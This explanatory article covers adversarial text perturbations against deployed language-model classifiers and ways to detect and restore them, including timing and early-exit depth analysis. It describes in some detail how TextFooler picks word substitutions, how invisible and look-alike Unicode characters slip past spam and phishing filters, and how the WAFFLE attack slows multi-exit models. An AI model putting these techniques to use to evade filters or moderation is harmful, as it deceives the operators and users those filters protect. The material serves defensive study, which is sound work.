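# Detecting and restoring adversarially perturbed text in deployed language systems

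## What a perturbed text is and where a deployed system can catch it

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, abusive or acceptable, or favourable and hostile film reviews. Companies run classifiers on email, text messages and user comments, usually without human review. The better classifiers are now mostly language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text. Someone who wants to get a message past such a model can flip its answer by changing one letter or one word, even though a person would read the text the same way. Researchers call this change an adversarial perturbation. An operator can try to detect the altered text or to restore it, which means replacing it with an estimate of the original.

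*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial perturbation to image recognition, where an attacker can change many pixel values by amounts too small to see. Letters and words, however, are discrete, so even the smallest edit replaces one symbol with another, and a reader may notice it or understand the sentence differently.

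### The three conditions

Suppose a film review x reads "The acting is terrible and the plot goes nowhere", and a model f correctly classifies it as negative. A change from x to x′ is an adversarial perturbation if it is small, a human reader understands both versions the same way, and the model's output changes, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). Most attackers want a wrong label, and their attacks are called misclassification attacks. A slowdown attack instead makes the model use more time or energy, whether or not the answer changes.

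The size of a change depends on the unit used to measure it. Edit distance, a common measure, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. "Terrlble" is one edit away from "terrible" and "horrific" is five away, but replacing "terrible" with either one changes only one word in a nine-word text.

The condition about the reader is harder to define, and it causes much of the disagreement over how serious these attacks are. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four constraints that an attack may have to meet: the meaning stays the same, the grammar stays correct, the wording overlaps with the original, and nobody suspects tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker's situation. Someone trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs correct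 grammar, for example, but a spammer can tolerate some errors.

### Letters, words and characters nobody sees

The simplest attacks change letters within a word, such as "terrible" to "terrlble". A reader easily recognizes the intended word, but a model has more trouble because it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "terrible" is typically one token. "Terrlble" is not in the vocabulary, so the model receives it as a few fragments that carry little of the word's sentiment.

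Word substitution introduces no spelling errors, so a spell-checker won't flag it. For example, "The acting is horrific and the plot goes nowhere" is good English and just as hostile as the original.

Other attacks use the gap between what a screen shows and what a computer stores. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, and homoglyphs, which are letters from different alphabets that look the same, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "e". If an attacker puts a zero-width space inside "terrible", or replaces its final "e" with the Cyrillic one, the review looks unchanged. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes two more methods, control characters that reverse the display order and backspace characters that remove letters from view. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that characters outside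 the model's dictionary become a catch-all "unknown" token or the wrong word pieces.

The damage varies greatly between models. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every character of school mathematics problems, so that "the" reached the model as six tokens. With one insertion per character, the open model Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% correct answers to 57.5%, and with three it fell to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner fell only from 94.4% to 88.5% and then to 70.6%. When the researchers split words into single letters without adding noise, Qwen3-32B lost less than three points, so the broken words alone explain little of the harm. The insertions in these tests are also much denser than an attacker needs for one film review.

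### How TextFooler picks its words

An attacker can scatter odd characters more or less at random, but word substitution needs a search. The standard example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested on several models in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. The strongest was BERT, Google's 2018 masked language model, which learned by predicting hidden words from the words around them. The attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker can only send texts to the model and read the label and confidence it returns.

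It begins by ranking the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops:

I(w) = f_negative(x) − f_negative(x without w)

(If deleting the word flips the label, the score also includes the rise in the wrong label's probability.) Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.96 for the whole review, 0.58 without "terrible" and 0.90 without "nowhere". The scores are 0.38 and 0.06, so TextFooler starts with "terrible". It gathers up to 50 close synonyms from a table of word vectors, removes those with a different part of speech, and puts each remaining one into the sentence. A second model compares each new sentence with the original, and TextFooler discards those that are too different. It then queries the target model with the rest. If "horrific" and another candidate both change the answer to "positive", TextFooler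 keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. If no candidate changes the answer, it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to "nowhere". The search doesn't take a detector into account, though an attacker who knows of one can add it.

On a set of short film reviews, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed about a sixth of the words, or about three in a twenty-word review, and needed 166 queries on average. Most of the drop came from using the ranking to choose which words to change. When the same number of words were picked at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

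Jin and colleagues reported that people gave the original and altered reviews the same label in 92% of cases, though the sample came from attacks on an older type of network than BERT. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's output scored 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree". In one of their examples, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" becomes "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a model that labels the second version negative is arguably correct. When they tightened the similarity thresholds until people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate against BERT on film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

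The drop matters for detection because a detector that scores well against the loose version of TextFooler may be detecting bad English. People told altered reviews from real ones 69.2% of the time with the loose attack and 58.8% with the strict one, where guessing gives 50%. The strict attack still succeeds one time in ten, which is enough for an attacker with many messages to send.

### Typos, odd prose and hidden instructions

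People typing in a hurry insert, drop, replace and transpose letters, the four kinds of slip listed in *Stumbling Blocks* (2024). Character attacks consist of the same edits, and some attackers deliberately copy honest mistakes. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that hit neighbouring keys or use common misspellings such as "acheive", so that the text passes for careless writing. An attack differs from a slip in intent, which cannot be read from the string. For example, "terrlble" could come from an attacker or from a scanner that misread one letter of a printed review. The best available clue is where the errors fall, since an attacker targets the words that drive the model's answer, while honest typos can appear anywhere.

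Unusual but genuine writing causes the same difficulty in detecting word substitution. A reviewer who likes rare adjectives, writes in dialect or quotes Shakespeare produces text that looks improbable by any average, even though nobody has tampered with it. Morris and colleagues point out that what counts as suspicious also depends on the setting. A sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework might look strange in an academic paper.

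Prompt injection and jailbreaks differ from perturbed text. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and an AI assistant follows them as though they came from its user. A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model produce what its makers meant it to refuse. According to the OECD's summary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, evasion comes under predictive AI, and prompt injection and misuse come under generative AI. The techniques overlap, though. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that the invisible characters now used against spam filters first became known as a way to hide instructions from people but leave them readable to AI assistants.

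Restoring a text is a workable way to tell whether the problem is a perturbation or the content itself. With the perturbation undone, the film review is an ordinary hostile review again, and the model labels it correctly. A hidden instruction to do something harmful remains harmful after decoding, because the harm lies in what the text says. Some cases involve both problems, such as a forbidden request with one misspelled word that gets it past a moderation filter. The misspelling is a perturbation aimed at the filter, and the request is a separate problem.

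### Systems that still face these attacks

Spam filters for text messages are the clearest current case. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent messages to three filtering apps on real phones, using a new SIM card so that the apps could not rely on sender history. Mezo, the best of the three, classified 89.6% of messages correctly before any alteration, but only 42.6% with invisible characters, 41.2% with look-alike letters, and 47.3% with an extra space inside a word. The other two apps scored between 40% and 55% on the same three attacks. Invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact on both Android and iPhone, while the characters that reverse the display order did not.

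Attackers also perturb text in email. Microsoft (2026) described a high-volume phishing campaign that split lure words such as "funding" with invisible characters so that filters would not recognise them. Hits on the company's detection signature rose sharply from February 9, 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. Attackers were already using this method by 2018. *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts a case from that year in which they broke up malicious links with zero-width characters to get past Office 365, and Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) reported invisible characters inside keywords.

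Perturbed text can also fool large general-purpose models used as classifiers. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used language models to write the perturbations and misled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024, on four sensitive classification tasks. The perturbed texts also fooled models that had not been used to create them.

### Where a check can sit

A message usually passes through four stages: character normalisation, tokenisation, the model, and the decision. Some systems also filter messages before these stages. For example, a phone operator's firewall can stop a spammer based on routing data and sending volume, whereas the apps that Salman and colleagues tested had access only to the message content.

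Normalisation converts the raw characters to a standard form. It can delete the zero-width space inside "terrible" and, with a table of look-alikes such as the one the Unicode Consortium publishes, turn the Cyrillic "е" back into a Latin one. A check at this point needs almost no extra computation, since it only has to count what normalisation removed. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'invisible' Unicode characters to sneak phishing lures into emails* relays the advice to normalise first and treat unexpected invisible characters as suspicious. Deciding which characters are unexpected is difficult, because some emoji contain invisible joining characters, ordinary Persian spelling uses an invisible non-joiner, and Russian is written in Cyrillic. That may be why Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious Unicode character detected in email* (2026) gives its alert a severity of only "informational".

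Salman and colleagues' tests of open spam models show how much this stage matters. Invisible characters lowered one RoBERTa model's score from 99.7% to 17.6%, but a DistilBERT model's only from 97.7% to 91.3%. This is probably because BERT-style tokenisers remove most control characters before splitting the text, while RoBERTa's works on the raw bytes. This cleaning does not affect look-alike letters, which lowered the DistilBERT model's score to 31.9%.

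After tokenisation, a detector can check whether a word has split into unusually many pieces. It can also compare the words with statistics from ordinary text, such as how rare "horrific" is or what probability a language model assigns it in that position. It can use measurements from inside the model too, including confidence, internal activations and computation time. Computation time can depend on the input in a multi-exit model, which stops at an early layer once its confidence is high enough. Finally, the system can delay its decision and rerun the text with a word removed or replaced to see whether the answer changes. Later checks generally take more computation. Each rerun takes as much as the original answer, while a character count takes almost none but cannot detect a correctly spelled substitute such as "horrific".

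### From a flag to a decision

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The operator then has four options. Accepting the input and logging the flag makes sense when little is at stake. Rejecting it protects against attackers but can turn away honest customers who use unusual words. Restoring it keeps the service running but risks rewriting a text that nobody had altered. Sending it to a person is the most careful option and the slowest. *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023) describes a system that combines several of these options. It flags a text, tries to replace the suspect words, and passes the cases it cannot settle to a security analyst.

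To see how researchers score a detector, suppose someone tests one on 100 adversarial and 1,000 clean reviews (the numbers are invented).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reviews | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean reviews | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, here 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. Attacks are usually far rarer in real traffic than in this table, so at the same rates, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged inputs.

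The detection rate and the false-positive rate both change when the operator moves the threshold. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second, doesn't depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three adversarial reviews score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the adversarial review scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.89. A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false-positive rates that a busy service needs.

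Restoration is measured by label recovery, which means that the model gives the correct answer again, whether or not the original wording comes back. If restoration turns "horrific" into "awful" and the model answers "negative", it has recovered the label but not the text. The recovery rate depends on whether it is calculated over the flagged texts or over all attacks. If a system flags 85 of 100 adversarial reviews and recovers the label for 68, its rate is 80% of the flagged reviews but 68% of all attacks, because the 15 it missed keep their wrong labels. Sabir and colleagues report that their system raised median accuracy on adversarial texts from zero to 92.98%, with BERT and RoBERTa as the models under attack. The starting accuracy is zero by definition, because a text counts as adversarial only if it fools the model.

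### What the field asked of its detectors

Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) found in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that most existing detection methods assumed the attack would use either misspellings or synonyms. They called for detectors that do not depend on the type of attack, and for methods that do not need spell-checkers or synonym lists, partly because listing the synonyms of every word is too slow for practical use. In the film review, a spell-checker catches "terrlble" but misses "horrific", and a synonym list does the reverse.

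More recent evidence supports the complaint, at least for defences that train the model on attacked texts. Salman and colleagues trained their spam classifiers on some attacks and then tested them on others. The protection carried over almost completely to attacks of the same class, but a substantial gap remained against attacks that use look-alike letters.

The survey also recommends testing defences on tasks other than classification, such as translation and question answering, and using measures that judge the defence itself rather than the accuracy of the model behind it. Running time looks promising for the survey's main recommendation because measuring it requires no dictionary or theory of the attack. Whether it can distinguish an altered review from a clean one depends on what else affects how long a text takes to process.

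## Why processing time varies from one text to another

The content of a text can affect running time in up to three ways, depending on the model. A text with more tokens takes more arithmetic. A multi-exit model may stop at an early layer for one text and run to the last layer for another. A model that writes an answer runs longer when the answer is longer. In an ordinary classifier, only the number of tokens causes variation, and its effect is the smallest of the three.

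### The number of tokens

BERT-base, the standard version of BERT, has twelve layers. Each layer updates every token's internal representation, partly by comparing the token with all the others in the text. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length in tokens, and the rest of the arithmetic grows in proportion to that length.

*GPU-Accelerated Optimization of Transformer-Based Neural Networks for Real-Time Inference* (Mukherjee and Cha, 2026) reports processing times for BERT-base on a single graphics card with heavily optimised software. A text of 32 tokens took 1.1 milliseconds, one of 128 took 2.1, and one of 512 took 12.8. Each extra token therefore added about 0.01 milliseconds for short texts, which include most film reviews and text messages, and about 0.03 milliseconds for long ones.

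On some systems, a few extra tokens add no processing time. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, found that BERT-base took the same time to process short texts in small batches, whatever their length. The graphics card finished each operation before the main processor had sent the next one, so a little more work on the card did not increase the total time. Padding can have the same effect. Graphics cards work on rectangular blocks of numbers, so many systems add blank tokens to bring each text to a fixed length. If that length is 128, a clean review of 9 tokens and an altered one of 13 are both processed as 128 tokens.

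In an ordinary classifier, two texts with the same number of tokens require the same amount of computation, regardless of their content. Both go through all twelve layers once, and the model returns a label without generating any text. If "horrific" and "terrible" are one token each, replacing one with the other doesn't change the running time, even when it changes the label.

### How misspelling adds tokens

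Misspelling a word usually changes the token count, since it breaks a familiar word into fragments. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) swapped, deleted or inserted letters in words that are normally a single token, and the misspelled words became two to five tokens. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) give examples for BERT in *Adv-BERT*, and *TokSuite* (2025) compares several tokenisers on the same typo.

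| Word | Tokens | Misspelling | Pieces | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| development | 1 | develoment | de, vel, oment | 3 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| development | 1 | develpoment | de, vel, p, oment | 4 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| development | 1 | develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment | 4 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| robustness | 2 | robustnesss | robust, ness, s | 3 | Sun and colleagues |
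| doctor (Llama 3.2) | 1 | doctro | do, ct, ro | 3 | *TokSuite* |
| doctor (Comma) | 2 | doctro | doc, tro | 2 | *TokSuite* |

The last row shows that the effect depends on the tokeniser. Comma's tokeniser already splits "doctor" in two, and the typo only moves the split. Correctly spelled words can also break into many pieces. BERT's tokeniser splits "adversarial" into four, as many as the worst misspelling of "development".

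Heavy attacks add far more tokens than a typo does. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested sixteen kinds of character edit on three models and found that the loss of correct answers closely followed the growth in token count, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.96. One model lost 72% of its correct answers when a zero-width space was added after every character, but only 2.6% with a character that reverses the display order, which barely affects the tokens. A much lighter attack is often enough. When Sun and colleagues put a single typo in the most influential word of each film review, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.9% to about 70%. Such a typo adds perhaps two or three tokens.

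### The layer where a multi-exit model stops

Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DeeBERT*, turned BERT into a multi-exit model by adding a small classifier after each layer. The small classifier gives each label a probability p, and the model then computes the entropy of those probabilities, which is low when one label has nearly all the probability:

H = −Σ p ln p

If the entropy H is below a preset threshold, the model returns the answer and stops. Otherwise the text goes on to the next layer. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If a layer gives "negative" a probability of 0.96, the entropy is 0.17 and the model stops there. At a probability of 0.60, the entropy is 0.67 and the model continues. With a threshold of zero, every text runs through all the layers. On film reviews, one setting cut BERT-base's running time by 40% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

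In an early-exit model, running time gives some information about how hard the text was to classify, which the token count does not. The exit rule determines what counts as hard. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes models that stop when two successive layers produce similar representations, and others that combine the answers of several exits or use a separate network trained to decide when to stop.

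*DE³-BERT* (2024) reports measurements that show how closely processing time follows the stopping layer. Its test set of 872 film reviews took 17.07 seconds (19.6 ms per review) when every review went through all twelve layers and 10.87 seconds (12.5 ms per review) when every review stopped after the first. Each additional layer therefore took about 0.65 ms, and most of the time did not depend on the stopping point. The measurements were also noisy. At a setting where the reviews used slightly more than one layer on average, the whole set took only 9.23 seconds. This is 1.9 ms per review less than with one layer each, an error equal to the time taken by about three layers. Layers and time still had a correlation of 0.96 across all sixteen settings, but each setting's time is a total over 872 reviews, and a detector has to judge reviews one at a time.

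### The length of the answer

A generative model writes one token at a time until it produces an end token, and each new token takes another pass through the network. Reasoning models write out their working, which is often hidden from the user, before they answer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that longer reasoning in the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B delayed the first visible word and reduced the number of requests the system could serve per second. If an altered prompt made a model reason for twice as long, running time would change far more than it would from a few extra input tokens.

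Answers to the same prompt vary in length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) took 1,000 prompts from real conversations and generated 100 answers to each. The lengths for a single prompt were heavy-tailed, with a few answers much longer than the rest. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) found that these occasional long answers can pull a prompt's average length far from its typical value, which makes one measured time a poor guide. The time to process the prompt is much more predictable than the time to generate the answer, according to *Beyond Prediction* (2026).

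A question's own difficulty also makes answers longer. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models on scientific questions, and some reasoning models wrote more than twice as many tokens for hard questions as for easy ones. Even among questions of similar difficulty, the standard deviation of these models' output length was 70–80% of the mean. If a typo made such a model write 20% more, the increase would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

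Some of this variation comes from the random choice of the first word. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small reasoning models on school mathematics problems. They kept the first 200 tokens of a model's reasoning, replaced only the opening "Okay" or "Alright" with "To", and let the model continue. For the smallest model, the average length of the remaining reasoning fell from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. The model normally samples its first word at random, so two runs on the same unaltered question can differ severalfold in length.

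### Noise in a live service

A live service adds variation that is unrelated to the text itself. *Exploiting Student Parallelism for Efficient GPU Inference of BERT-like Models* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the main causes for online classifiers. Graphics cards are most efficient when they process many texts together, so a service queues incoming texts until it has enough for a batch, and the first to arrive wait longest. The queues grow when traffic surges. The service also pads the shorter texts in each batch to the length of the longest.

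A review's measured processing time can depend mostly on other users' texts in the same batch. In Mukherjee and Cha's measurements, a batch of 32 texts took 9.4 ms at 32 tokens each and 128.4 ms at 512. A short review could take either time, depending on whether its batch included a long document. A typo in the review would add only a few hundredths of a millisecond.

Processing time also depends on the hardware. The same 128-token text took 2.1 ms on Mukherjee and Cha's main card and 0.91 ms on a faster one, so a service that uses both would record quite different times for it. A service may also cache earlier work, which makes it faster to process a repeated text or one that begins like an earlier text. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, point out that requests share schedulers and memory, so one request that needs a lot of computation can slow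 down the others. Memory access can also change processing time even when the number of operations stays the same.

An operator can remove part of this noise by starting the timer only when a batch enters the model, and by recording the batch size, the padded length and the graphics card used. In laboratory tests, Mukherjee and Cha went further by fixing the card's clock speed, keeping other programs off it and discarding the first ten runs, but none of these steps is practical for a busy spam filter.

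### A timing detector, step by step

The simplest detector compares the time a text took with the time a clean text of that length normally takes. The operator first collects clean traffic and records the length L and running time t of each text. For short texts a straight line is usually a good enough fit:

expected time = a + bL

For an ordinary classifier, L has to be the number of characters. If L were the number of tokens, the line would already account for the extra tokens that a typo creates, and the detector would subtract the signal it is meant to detect.

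The next step is to take the residual, which is the measured time minus the expected time. The operator divides it by σ, the standard deviation of the residuals on clean texts, to get the suspicion score z:

z = (t − a − bL) / σ

The threshold is the score that only a chosen share of clean texts exceed. If that share, the false-positive rate, is 1% and the noise is normally distributed, the threshold is 2.33. Real delays often have a long upper tail, so an operator should estimate the threshold from clean traffic instead of taking it from a statistical table.

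Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) used the same subtraction in an attack on an image detector, described in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*. They timed the detector on black images of various sizes, fitted a line to the times, and subtracted the predicted time from the time for a real image. This isolated a step that depended on what the image showed. Running time can therefore reveal information about a model's internal state to anyone who can send queries and time the replies.

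Now take the review "The acting is terrible and the plot goes nowhere", which has 48 characters (all the timings in this example are invented). Suppose a is 3 ms and b is 0.01 ms per character, so the expected time is 3.48 ms. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 ms. An attacker misspells "terrible" and "nowhere" without changing their length, and the extra tokens add 0.2 ms on average. The mean score of the altered reviews rises by

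d = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

The detector flags a text of this length only if processing it takes more than 3.48 + 2.33 × 0.8 = 5.34 ms. The altered review takes 3.68 ms on average, well below that threshold.

To get the AUC, compare one altered and one clean review. The difference between their scores has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √2, because both scores contain independent noise. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, the altered review scores higher with probability

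AUC = Φ(0.25 / √2) = Φ(0.18) ≈ 0.57

The detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of altered reviews above the threshold:

1 − Φ(2.33 − 0.25) = 1 − Φ(2.08) ≈ 0.019

The detector flags about two altered reviews in a hundred, and one clean review in a hundred.

Averaging over many queries from one sender helps, because the noise in an average of n independent scores shrinks by √n while the shift stays at 0.25. To detect 95% of such senders and still flag only 1% of honest ones, the shift must cover both margins, 2.33 for the false alarms and 1.64 for the misses:

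0.25 × √n = 2.33 + 1.64 = 3.97, so n = (3.97 / 0.25)² ≈ 252

A bulk spammer may well send 250 messages from one account, but most will arrive before the detector has enough evidence. If only half of the messages are altered, the average shift is half as large and the operator needs about 1,000 messages.

The queries also have to be independent, which is hard to guarantee. Suppose the server runs slightly fast or slow for as long as a sender is active, and this shared error has a standard deviation of 0.2 ms. Averaging cannot remove this error, so even with unlimited queries, the noise in the average would be as large as the attack's effect, and the detection rate would stay at about 9%.

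The hypothetical delay of 0.2 ms is high for a fast system. Mukherjee and Cha's figures imply 0.01 ms per token for short texts, so 0.2 ms corresponds to about twenty extra tokens. Two typos like those in "development" would add four to six tokens, or about 0.05 ms. With the same noise, the operator would then need about 4,000 queries. A slower system would show a larger delay, but probably also more noise.

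### Counting tokens instead of timing them

An operator who runs the classifier can count a text's tokens without timing anything, because the tokeniser has already listed them. If each of the nine words in the film review is one token and each typo splits its word into three, the count rises from 9 to 13. Unlike the processing time, this count doesn't depend on what else the server is doing. The operator can apply the same method to it, fitting the expected number of tokens to the number of characters and examining the residual. Some natural variation remains, since a clean text about adversarial attacks also has many tokens for its length, but that variation affects timing too.

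For a fixed-depth classifier, a detector based on processing time cannot outperform one that makes good use of the token count. The text affects the amount of arithmetic only through its number of tokens, and any other variation in the measured time is noise. An operator who had the token count could reproduce the timing detector by adding random numbers to the count, which would only make detection worse.

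The same reasoning applies to multi-exit models, where one can record the exit layer, and to generative models, where one can count the output tokens. Xin and colleagues and *DE³-BERT* both measured savings in layers because running times varied between runs. Timing is still useful to someone who cannot get these counts, such as a customer of a closed service, and against slowdown attacks, which do harm through the delay itself.

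Of the three counts, the stopping layer is the most promising for detecting a misclassification attack. It depends on how the model processes the text as well as on the spelling, so it could in principle reveal a substitution like "horrific" that adds no tokens. This would work only if the model were less certain about altered texts than clean ones in its early layers, and an attack that makes the model confidently wrong could have the opposite effect.

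## Whether adversarial text takes longer to process

Running time can expose a misclassification attack only if four conditions hold. The perturbation must change how much the model computes, and that change must affect the measured time. The difference in time must exceed the normal variation between clean texts and between runs. The attacker must also be unable to control this difference, or the next attack will take a normal amount of time.

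A fixed-depth classifier uses no more computation when "horrific" replaces "terrible", so multi-exit models are the fairer test. The most detailed measurements come from *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023), which reports attacks on three multi-exit designs.

### Ordinary attacks on three multi-exit designs

DeeBERT stops when the entropy at one exit is low enough. PABEE, short for patience-based early exit, stops when several exits in a row predict the same label. PastFuture combines the predictions of the exits it has passed with estimates of what later exits would predict. Coalson and colleagues built DeeBERT on BERT-base and the other two on ALBERT-base, a smaller variant of BERT that also has twelve layers. They tested the models on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. These include RTE, where the model decides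 whether one sentence follows from another; QNLI, where it decides whether a sentence answers a question; and QQP, where it decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

Their main measure, efficacy, is close to 1 when most texts stop early and close to 0 when most run to the last layer. Gu and colleagues describe it as the area under a curve that plots the share of texts already classified against the share of the full computation spent. This area works out as

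efficacy ≈ 1 − (average computation / full computation)

An efficacy of 0.34 means the average text uses about 66% of the full computation, or eight of the twelve layers. This is consistent with the study by Coalson and colleagues, who tuned DeeBERT to run 1.5 times as fast as the full model, which is 67% of the computation, and measured efficacies of 0.34 to 0.36 on clean texts.

They then ran TextFooler, a second misclassification attack called A2T, and their own slowdown attack, WAFFLE. WAFFLE uses the same kind of word search but is designed to leave every early exit uncertain, whether or not the label changes. The table gives some of the results for TextFooler and the version of WAFFLE based on it.

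| Design | Task | Accuracy, clean → TextFooler | Efficacy, clean | Efficacy, TextFooler | Efficacy, WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | RTE | 63% → 48% | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| DeeBERT | QNLI | 88% → 78% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DeeBERT | QQP | 92% → 67% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| PABEE | RTE | 79% → 34% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| PABEE | QNLI | 91% → 33% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| PABEE | QQP | 92% → 31% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
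| PastFuture | RTE | 74% → 41% | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| PastFuture | QNLI | 92% → 52% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| PastFuture | QQP | 92% → 50% | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

TextFooler barely changed DeeBERT's depth on RTE and QNLI, where the average altered text used about a quarter of a layer more than the clean one. On QQP, altered texts finished about half a layer sooner than clean ones, so a detector that flags slow texts would have rated them as safer. The exception was CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical. Processing took longer there, and efficacy fell from 0.34 to 0.20. However, a clumsy synonym can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, which changes the correct answer, so some of these texts may not be adversarial perturbations.

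DeeBERT's RTE result is weaker evidence than it looks because TextFooler lowered accuracy by only 15 points, so most of the texts in the average had not fooled the model. PABEE gives a cleaner comparison on the same task because its accuracy fell by 45 points. Its average depth still rose by only about a quarter of a layer.

PastFuture reacted much more strongly. On QNLI, TextFooler raised its average depth from six layers to nearly ten. Coalson and colleagues conclude that standard attacks are ineffective at causing slowdowns, and attribute PastFuture's result to a design more sensitive to input changes. Whatever the cause, the difference is large enough that depth could help detect TextFooler on PastFuture. But depth would be almost useless on PABEE's RTE task and misleading on DeeBERT's QQP task, so an operator would have to measure the effect separately for each model and task.

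### How patience affects depth

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced PABEE in *BERT Loses Patience*. Each layer has a small classifier that predicts a label. A counter goes up by one when a layer predicts the same label as the layer before it, and returns to zero when the label changes. The model stops when the counter reaches a preset number, called the patience, which was six in the main tests of both studies.

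Suppose every layer labels the film review "negative". The first prediction has nothing to match, so the counter reaches six at layer 7, the earliest possible stop. If "horrific" makes every layer predict "positive", the altered review also stops at layer 7 and takes the same time. If the first three layers predict "negative" and the rest "positive", the counter restarts at layer 4 and the model stops at layer 10. The stopping depth reflects disagreement between layers, so it can't reveal an attack that fools all of them.

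Zhou and colleagues reported that this rule makes the model more resistant to TextFooler, because the attacker has to fool several classifiers at once. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, the attack left ordinary ALBERT with 9.8% accuracy and PABEE with 30.2%. On Yelp reviews, the figures were 7.3% and 18.1%. PABEE also increased the number of queries the attacker needed, but only by about 10% on MNLI and 7% on Yelp. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and queries in this test, not whether the altered texts took longer to process.

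Coalson and colleagues' test of PABEE on MNLI fills in part of this gap. TextFooler lowered accuracy to 25%, close to the earlier result, and lowered efficacy from 0.28 to 0.17. WAFFLE lowered efficacy to 0.05, so nearly every text ran to the last layer. Requiring consecutive layers to agree makes the label harder to change but the model easier to delay, since one layer with a different prediction restarts the count. In one example, WAFFLE changed "a cookie-cutter movie, a cut-and-paste job" to "a cookie-cutter cinematography, a cut-and-paste worked". The original stopped at layer 7, while the altered text ran through all twelve.

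### Why a fooled model may still stop early

The texts that slowed the models looked much like those that only caused wrong answers. Among 100 of the most effective WAFFLE texts on QQP, 84% had a subject and verb that didn't agree, and 31% had a changed name. Coalson and colleagues found the same flaws in the output of TextFooler and A2T. In samples from two tasks, they also found no relationship between the share of words changed and the number of extra layers the models used.

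The WAFFLE paper suggests, but does not report a test of this, that ordinary attacks make the model confident in the wrong answer, so it still exits early, while WAFFLE lowers its confidence in every answer. This explanation fits DeeBERT well, which exits early only when its entropy is low, so any wrong answer from an early layer is a confident one. But TextFooler ends its search as soon as the label changes, even if the model has little confidence in the new label, so it may not always raise confidence. Recording the entropy at each exit for clean and altered texts would settle the question.

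According to Gu and colleagues, Varma and colleagues found in 2024 that TextFooler and two similar attacks slow down multi-exit BERT as a side effect. They traced slowdowns to confidence that rises and falls from layer to layer. These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Coalson and colleagues, whose own results range from slightly faster to much slower depending on the design and task. Together, the two studies make it hard to defend any general rule about whether adversarial text is slow.

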